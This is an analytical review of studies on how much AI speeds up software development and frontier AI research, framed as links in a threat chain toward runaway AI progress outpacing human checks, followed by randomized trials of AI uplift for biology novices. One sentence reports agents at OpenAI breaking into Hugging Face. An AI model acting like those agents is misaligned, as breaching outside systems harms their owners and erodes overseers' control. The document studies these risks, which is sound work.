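The 2.09 figure also includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company over that period. In their main estimate, He et al. compare each developer with colleagues in the same month and put the effect of AI at 1.46 times by April 2026. The effect was about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and grew with use. It was also larger in newer projects. In projects started before 2022, it was small enough that it could be due to chance, which fits the slowdown METR found in mature open-source projects.

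Finished work barely moved at Chen and Stratton's firms, while this company doubled its pull requests and merged nearly all of them. Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different stages:

| | Pull requests | Finished software |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton, agents | +23% | No detectable rise, probably at most 12% |
| Demirer and colleagues, interactive agents | +65% | Releases +20% |
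| He and colleagues, main estimate | +46% | Not measured |

All three teams found an increase in pull requests. The study by He and colleagues had no data on releases or resolved issues, so it can't contradict a small gain at those stages. The other differences in the first column are unsurprising, because Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a firm that had adopted AI, including people who rarely used it, while He and colleagues studied an enthusiastic company with no limit on AI spending.

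The flat merge rate is harder to reconcile with a review bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Human review was a bottleneck here too, but the company coped, mostly by relying on it less. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

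Chen and Stratton found that more code needed revision after firms adopted agents, but He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests went through no more rounds of review than others. AI may have written better code at the company He and colleagues studied, or the company's overloaded reviewers may have asked for fewer changes.

### Weaker on cause, further along the chain

None of these teams assigned AI tools at random. A developer may adopt an agent just as a busy project begins, and the project would raise both commits and releases even if the agent had no effect. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying their method to tools without AI. Developers who bought a GitHub Pro subscription showed no lasting rise in commits. Among those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, commits rose 23%, though some of that may be a real benefit of Docker. Busy periods could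 explain part of the 109% gain from interactive agents, but probably not most of it.

The estimate from He and colleagues depends more on the method. Averaged over the months after adoption, the gain in pull requests is about 42% in their simplest model and 22% when they control for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted give 14% and 18%, and neither result is clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. That is plausible, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

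A randomised trial would settle more of this, but one that randomised individual developers would have trouble measuring a review bottleneck. If a company gave AI to a random half of its developers, their colleagues, including those in the control group, would have to review the extra code and would have less time for their own work. The control group's output would fall, making AI look better than it is. He and colleagues' comparison of developers within one company may have the same problem. Chen and Stratton mostly avoided it by comparing whole firms. To randomise at that level, researchers would have to persuade hundreds of firms to let random assignment determine when they could use AI, then wait months for the results. METR's 2025 trial gives much better evidence that AI changed how long tasks took, but it didn't measure what happened to the code after each task was finished.

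### Are the bottlenecks temporary?

A common reply is that firms have only just started to adapt. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* argues that reorganisation, training and better tools will reveal the gains "sooner than later". It suggests firms may be early in a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity falls while they invest in a new technology and rises later. Demirer himself, in an interview with Eastwood, blames ways of working that predate AI and recommends moving people to the later stages of development.

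There is some evidence for this reply. Releases rose about twice as much with interactive agents as with autocomplete, and Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as AI takes over later stages. But releases rose more with agents because coding rose much more, and the share of the coding gain that carries through to releases has not clearly increased so far. On the log scale, the gain in releases was about 0.3 times the gain in commits for autocomplete and 0.25 times for interactive agents, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

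Automating review is the most direct way to remove the bottleneck. Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues that AI agents can now serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people can, and that keeping humans as mandatory reviewers of AI-written code is a dead end. The programmer Ronacher replies that review "cannot really be automated". In his view, as long as we believe machines can't be held accountable, people need to understand the code machines write. He suggests projects could limit how much code they accept.

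The company that He and colleagues studied partly did what Monperrus proposed. It merged more code, and the researchers found no sudden drop in quality. This is decent evidence that a firm can ease the review bottleneck within a year. It is weaker evidence that the automated reviews were as good, because the study's measures can miss security flaws, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. Reviews in which a person wrote comments also remained slower than before the surge, so the company had not sped up careful human review.

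The company got its extra speed partly by checking less, so the speedup is not independent of a later link in the chain from AI coding to runaway AI research, the claim that human checks fail to keep up. An estimate of how often checks fail, if based on firms that still review every change, will probably be too low for the firms that have sped up the most.

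## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

A randomised trial of the link from faster researchers to faster AI progress would be hard to run, because the progress comes from whole companies. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and none is likely to give up AI for a year to serve as a control group. For Anthropic, though, two figures can be compared. A composed estimate from July 2026 implies that AI was making Anthropic's research 1.77 times as fast, and METR's assessment of November 2026 found Anthropic's models improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The agreement gets much weaker if both figures have to describe the same quantity over the same months, so the estimate was a less successful prediction than it first appears.

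### From lines of code to research output

Thomas Kwa of METR supplied most of the estimate in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026). He starts from Anthropic's eightfold rise in mean merged code per contributor between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Because this is a mean, a few very prolific people could account for much of the rise. He uses it to estimate "researcher uplift", which is how many times faster all the researchers would have to work, at everything they do, to gain as much as they gain from AI.

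His simplest model is a standard one in economics, the Cobb–Douglas function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If the other work stays the same and code grows by a factor of *M*, research output grows by a factor of *M*^β. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, research output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. Each doubling of code then raises research output by only 41%, because the thinking, reading and discussion haven't grown.

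The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between code and other research work. Cobb–Douglas sets σ at 1, which means that extra code always adds something, however little other work goes with it. Kwa also tried other values:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding that would explain 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
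| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column barely changes because the model assumes that researchers spend their time where it is most useful. If extra code were nearly useless without more ideas, they would spend less time coding, and only an enormous hourly speedup could produce eight times the code. That speedup would free almost all of their coding time for other work. If code could easily replace other work, they would code more, and a modest hourly speedup would be enough. When code output has grown by a factor close to *e*², or about 7.4, the uplift is nearly the same in both cases.

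Kwa also concludes that σ is at least 0.5, since he doubts that Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times as fast per hour or spend less than 17% of their time coding. The model of ordinary software development in the previous section fitted best at σ = 0.25, which in Kwa's model would require coding to be about 270 times as fast. The two values needn't agree, because they describe different kinds of work. But Kwa's argument for 0.5 holds only if researchers write code because it is worth their time. If they write a lot of it because agents make it easy or fun, the volume of code is weak evidence about σ.

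The share of time spent coding affects the uplift much more. Kwa uses 50% because that is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, but he says he is quite unsure about it. The uplift would be 1.87 at 30% and 4.29 at 70%.

### Wordy code and barely useful code

The formula also gives every new line the same weight as an old one, although AI code tends to be longer. Kwa looked at ten developers from METR's 2025 trial who had worked both with and without AI, and the data were consistent with their writing 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when using AI. Adjusting for his central value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.09.

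He doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then rose to 5.8 times and later 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, so a switch from human to AI style can't explain much of the later increase.

People also use AI to write code they would never have written by hand. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR use it to build a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. To allow for this, he split code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts and assumed that the speedup for high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. The uplift is then between 2.33 and 2.66, or between 1.84 and 2.08 with the correction for wordiness as well.

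Nate Rush, also at METR, gave these problems more weight in a comment on Kwa's draft. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold, which makes the uplift about 1.6. Rush still finds an uplift of two plausible, but he objects to inferring so much from one metric.

AI help with work other than coding would raise the figure. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. AI probably does help with some of it, since Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, though it remains much worse at choosing goals. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5.

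### Adding compute

Researchers who work nearly three times as fast still have to run their experiments on the same chips. To allow for this, Kwa borrows a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

research speed = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

If compute stays fixed, the second term is 1 and research goes 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take a researcher uplift of 3.52. Anthropic's compute isn't fixed, though. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which by this rule multiplies research speed by another 1.6. He leaves that out because he wants to know what AI adds.

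This is another Cobb–Douglas function, so it assumes that faster researchers can always partly make up for scarce compute. If they can't, because the experiments that matter need a fixed amount of compute, 1.77 is too high.

The two exponents multiply to 0.275, so about a quarter of the coding gain reaches research speed on the log scale. That is close to the pass-through from commits to releases among developers on GitHub. But researchers measured that ratio, while this one follows from two exponents that nobody has measured at Anthropic. The composed estimate changes a lot with the assumptions:

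| Assumption | Growth in useful code | Researcher uplift | Research speed at fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of time on coding, every line counts | 8 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| 30% of time on coding | 8 | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| 70% of time on coding | 8 | 4.29 | 2.23 |
| Half of time, code 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| Half of time, Rush's discounts | 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.29 |

### What METR found at Anthropic

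METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to a summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the material included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, counts of code, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

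The unreleased models matter to this result because, Mowshowitz says, someone looking only at the public ones could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

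METR's overall judgement is less precise than the index. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration, and the index favours tasks whose results are easy to verify. But growth may have sped up again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model changes in practice. METR's team disagreed about these points, though most of those who worked on the assessment settled on a factor of about two. They had reason to expect a smaller speedup, because research usually runs into diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on compute.

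### How much of the acceleration came from AI

The index shows that progress sped up, but not why. Infobae reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, again with a lot of uncertainty. METR couldn't compare Anthropic with an identical company that worked without AI, so it had to consider other explanations and see how much of the acceleration they left unexplained.

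METR is confident that one of them, faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, didn't cause the acceleration, although this compute did keep growing. Faster compute growth had been a natural explanation. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes Greenblatt's view that bigger or better pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) was behind much of the improvement in that generation of models. METR's finding counts against bigger pretraining. Better pretraining is still possible, but then we would have to ask whether AI helped to improve it.

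New techniques can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined an earlier period and found that models trained to reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. That difference is at least as large as the change METR measured. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

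Higher spending may also explain the acceleration. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which is often easier than advancing the frontier. Both explanations remain possible even if training compute is ruled out as the cause. A company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

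Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he replies that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious if faster progress is dangerous. Publication might not have settled much, since METR reports that a lot of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

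AI agents working alone made only small gains in a test described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped it up by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people achieve a 1% speedup for about $2,500, which would mean about 4% for $10,000. This is consistent with the 80%, because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them.

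### What the staff reported

In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and a gain for one person needn't speed up the company by as much. The answers are also far from the rest of the evidence. Under Greenblatt's rule, a researcher uplift of 12 would make research nearly four times as fast, which is above METR's whole range. The 2025 developer trial is another reason to discount them.

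METR had been just as sceptical of a survey that suggested the opposite. In February 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey in a risk report as part of its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions needed better framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

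METR also had a more basic objection, which was that Anthropic had argued about AI automating research completely, when research could speed up a lot and become dangerous well before that. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of other evidence that had come out since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the risk report alone.

### Why 1.77 and 1.9 are not a match

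Kwa's figure is for the second quarter of 2026, while METR's 1.9 covers the whole year from October 2025. Applying the same exponents to Anthropic's quarterly code output gives 1.29 for the last quarter of 2025, 1.62 for the first quarter of 2026 and 1.77 for the second, an average of 1.56. Code output probably kept rising over the summer, which would raise the average. But research takes months to show up in a finished model, so a fair prediction for the year might be lower still.

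The starting points also differ. Kwa compares the present with 2021–2024, when AI wrote little code. METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, by which time AI was already helping.

The bigger problem is that the two figures measure different things. Greenblatt's rule gives the speed of research at fixed compute, but a model's index score also rises when the company uses more compute to train it. Suppose half of the index's growth before October 2025 came from extra training compute and half from research. Compute didn't start growing faster, so if research went 1.77 times as fast, the index would rise only 0.5 + (0.5 × 1.77) = 1.39 times as fast. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, research would have to go 2.8 times as fast. The half is only an example, but if training compute contributed anything, the two figures shouldn't be equal.

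Both estimates are also very uncertain. The composed estimate runs from 1.29 to 2.23 in the table above, and METR's judgement from 1.3 to 3. Ranges that wide overlap easily. The comparison still has some value, because an index that hadn't sped up at all would have counted against Kwa's model. But it mostly supports the weaker claim that some of the gain in coding reaches AI progress.

The two estimates may not be fully independent either. Kwa works at METR, and the assessors at Anthropic also had data on lines of code. If they relied partly on those data to conclude that AI caused most of the acceleration, the same evidence is counted twice. Outsiders can't check this from the public version of the report.

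Finally, the index consists of well-specified tasks, and much research isn't well specified. Naam compares forecasts from such benchmarks with records of real work inside AI companies. He calculates that at OpenAI, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and that at Google the figure is about 9 minutes. Estimates based on the index put these task lengths more than 30 times higher. Anthropic may well be improving its models twice as fast on tasks like those in the index, but more slowly on the tasks its researchers find hardest.

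### Earlier estimates

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If he meant research speed at fixed compute, his own rule implies a researcher uplift of about 1.3 to 1.6. Redwood Research's earlier *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* suggested that AI might speed up research *engineering* by around two times by early 2027. If engineering is half of research labour, that gives an uplift of 1.41, which falls within the same range. So the low forecast and the 1.77 can come from the same rule, with different guesses about how much AI helps researchers.

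Anthropic's public estimates rose during the year. In its April report on Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, the company put the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. By late September, Mowshowitz notes, its estimate was at least 1.5 times, and the estimate of 1.7 came later. These estimates are consistent if progress was speeding up. However, METR reviewed public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

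McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. If the analysis includes how much faster progress was in each quarter, outsiders could at least compare that with the code figures for the same months.

### OpenAI's inputs, process and outputs

OpenAI has published more of its data. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), separates the inputs to research, the process that turns them into better models, and the outputs.

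The inputs grew fastest. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the agents' daily work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

OpenAI estimated how often agents finish real research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the agents improved, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

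The change in outputs looks much smaller. iXBT reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. This would be an acceleration of 17% at most, and even that is doubtful, because OpenAI says its models score higher on its version of the index than on the original. The three sets of figures also cover different periods, so dividing one by another wouldn't give a reliable pass-through. Still, progress has so far sped up far less than the elevenfold rise in agent work.

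A rise in the number of experiments doesn't establish the link either. In September OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per researcher who ran any, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that the available compute had grown too. The rise could have come from the added compute or from faster researchers.

OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. This is a better question than "how much faster are you?" because it makes people compare AI with resources whose value they know. Under Greenblatt's rule, losing 30% of compute slows research to 0.7^0.45, or 85% of its former speed, so agents worth that much make research about 1.17 times as fast. The headcount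 answer gives about 1.3 times, assuming that a 40% smaller team means 40% less labour. The choices were hypothetical, but both results are much lower than 1.77.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

Self-sustaining acceleration in AI research would need more than a doubling of productivity. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one more index point raises productivity by about 9%, short of the 15% that such acceleration would require.

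One way to read these two numbers is that each further point takes about 15% more research to reach at the same pace, and that AI now supplies 9 of those 15 percentage points, leaving 6 for extra staff and compute. The same growth in staff and compute would therefore support 2.5 times as many points a year (15 ÷ 6) as without AI's help.

So a company could double its rate of progress, or slightly more, with a loop well below the threshold. The faster pace would last only as long as the company kept adding staff and compute. METR's result is therefore compatible with the estimate that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself.

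But the result is sensitive to small errors in the 9%. If the true figure were 12%, staff and compute would have to supply only 3 points, and progress would be five times as fast. At 15%, they would not have to supply any. Since the 9% is rough and probably rising, we can take only limited reassurance from it about the next few years.

Progress could also slow if research ran short of compute, data or new ideas. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

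### From faster progress to harm

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, that establishes only one more link in the threat chain. Faster progress could also bring useful medicines and better security sooner. The chain continues only if capabilities advance faster than the work of checking and controlling them, which METR's estimate of the acceleration doesn't measure.

There is a little evidence about how much checking companies do. OpenAI recorded a 77% rise in staff time spent on safety and alignment between January and September 2026, partly from new hires and partly from existing researchers moving over. Growth picked up after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But a company with much more capable agents may need more than 77% extra work to keep the same level of control, and nobody has published an estimate of how much.

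It would also help to know whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other AI research. If it does, faster progress might leave the balance between the two unchanged. But if safety research depends more on slow human judgement, the same tools could leave it further behind, even if nobody's priorities change.

Some checks take a fixed amount of calendar time. During roughly the 11 weeks METR spent on its assessment, Anthropic finished training two more models, according to the dates in The Indian Express. Testing whether this pace makes checks fail would require records of how long reviewers had to examine each model and which problems they missed.

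## Novices in a biology laboratory

The threat chain for biological weapons starts with someone who intends harm, often imagined as a person with no scientific training. Broadly, this person must acquire knowledge, make a workable plan, get materials and a place to work, do the laboratory work, and use the result. The worry is that a lack of expertise used to stop nearly everyone early on, and that AI now supplies that expertise.

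Researchers can safely test the knowledge and planning stages with written questions, and the laboratory stage with harmless organisms. They can only partly imitate the search for materials, and they can't test use at all. Two studies published in February 2026 covered the testable stages. AI helped novices a lot on written and computer-based tasks, but a randomized trial in a real laboratory found no clear gain.

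### Eight weeks at the bench

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the laboratory trial's co-authors (METR, 2026). But nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do work they couldn't otherwise do. Earlier hands-on studies were short or involved ten people or fewer.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory run by Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

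The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

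The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network for the other group. Four of the 76 participants in that group admitted occasionally using AI for the study, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. The trial therefore had the kind of control group that METR was losing among software developers at about the same time.

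| Task | Completed with AI | Completed with internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| Cells, DNA and virus (the core sequence) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

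The last row gives the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial began. Four people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five without it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, AI would have looked slightly helpful.

Completing the "sequence" meant passing three separate tests. Participants didn't have to carry their own products from one task to the next, buy materials, or set up a laboratory. The trial was closer to an end-to-end test than a set of written questions is, but it left out some of the steps where a real project could fail.

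Multiplying the success rates for separate tasks would have underestimated how many people finished, as in the earlier example of skilled and unskilled attackers. In the internet group, 14 people assembled the DNA and nine produced the virus. At least five people did both, whereas fewer than two would have if success at one task had been unrelated to success at the other.

### What a trial of this size could detect

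A trial's power is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. But the tasks were much harder than they expected, and the trial's nine successes provide little information about what caused them.

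If AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, about five people in the internet group and ten in the AI group would finish on average. Chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to AI about 14% of the time, which is above Hong and colleagues' 5% threshold for statistical significance. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to meet that threshold.

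Because both counts would also vary from one trial to the next, the test that Hong and colleagues used would detect a true doubling only about 29% of the time. They calculated 36% power for a slightly smaller effect, perhaps because they used a different approximation, but either figure is far too low. A trial would need roughly 380 people per group, about five times as many as this one had, for 90% power to detect a doubling from 6.6%.

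The trial didn't show that AI affected completion of the core sequence, but it didn't rule out an effect either. The confidence interval for the AI group's completion rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the data are consistent with AI making no difference and also with AI doubling the completion rate.

In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial's results are hard to reconcile with a gain that large, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9.

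Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models didn't "substantially increase" completion of complex laboratory procedures. This is fair if "substantially" refers to percentage points. But the ratio of success rates matters when estimating the threat from a large number of would-be attackers, because doubling a small success rate doubles the expected number of successes, and the trial can't rule out a doubling.

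### Signs of a smaller benefit

The best evidence that AI helped comes from growing cells. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. The difference in final success was just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, it was significant, at 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without. Excluding people who dropped out can undo some of the balance that randomization creates, but the two groups lost almost equal numbers. The researchers also made several comparisons without adjusting for the greater chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

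Hong and colleagues then broke the last four tasks into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. This result is weaker than it seems because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so a few extra people getting well into a task would put the AI group ahead at several steps. Still, AI may have helped people start work that would otherwise have deterred them.

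To get more information from so few successes, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, even though the raw completion rate was lower with AI.

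They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered test. It also relies on the tasks being similar enough that results on one are evidence about the others. Nearly four-fifths of the successes came from the two easiest tasks, so we can't be sure that AI helps as much with the hard ones. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that isn't statistically significant. I think a modest benefit is the most likely explanation of the data, but the trial alone isn't strong evidence for one.

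### Written and computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains when novices worked only on paper or on a computer. The 57 participants worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. They used either several mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone.

Ten participants without a science background did the written tasks, alternating between using AI and working without it. The other 47 had a science or engineering background and could program. Each typically did one computing task, either with AI or without it.

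On average, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where the odds of success are

odds = probability of success ÷ probability of failure

At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, which correspond to an accuracy of about 18%, roughly three and a half times the original 5%.

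| Written test | Internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. A few participants also found questions from two of the public tests online, and all the written answers came from ten people. But these problems can't easily explain gains this large on several tests.

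The true gain was probably smaller at the bench than on the written tasks, and low statistical power alone doesn't explain the difference between the studies. The pooled laboratory estimate has an upper limit of 2.6 times. The lower limit for the written tasks, starting from 5% accuracy, works out at about 2.4 times, so the two ranges barely overlap. However, the participants and tasks also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the move from a screen to a laboratory.

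### Why the gains did not reach the bench

One reason may be that many written tests reward finding or recalling information, which AI does very well. Zhang and colleagues have some accidental evidence for this from a long virology task in which they gave every participant the paper that explained the underlying method. The internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, so the AI group's usual advantage disappeared. The researchers suspect this happened because participants no longer needed to search for information. The evidence is weak because the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help.

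A written question also presents a problem that someone else has identified and described. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, and an expert chose which details to include in each. A novice at the bench has to notice the problem and describe it before an AI can help. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to do this, or to recognise a bad answer.

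In the DNA task, the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but were about equally likely to request the right ones.

Bad advice may have mattered more than the first analysis suggested. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a research institute, reanalyzed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans describe in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Sixty of the 77 participants had requested materials for the DNA task, and the first analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But many of those 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a workable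 plan at their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

Twelve people succeeded at the bench. If all 56 who requested materials had a good plan, the success rate at the bench was 21%, and a lack of hand skill looks like the main obstacle. If only 29 had a good plan, the rate was 41%, and about half of the 56 had already failed at planning, which seemed to be a stage where AI helps most.

This changes what we should expect from a better model. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 participants (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate is optimistic, because the 29 may also have been better at lab work than the rest.

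How people used the AI may also have mattered. In the written study, AI models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. On a test of molecular biology, AI alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the AI tended to do better, which suggests that some participants overruled correct answers. But deferring to the AI would have been a poor strategy for the DNA task, where it was often wrong.

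In the laboratory, heavy users of the AI were not clearly more successful than light users. But people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model can't easily assess someone's cells without an image of them.

Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by doing or by watching someone else, may also matter. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a movement from a video than from a description. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group's confidence in AI fell, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

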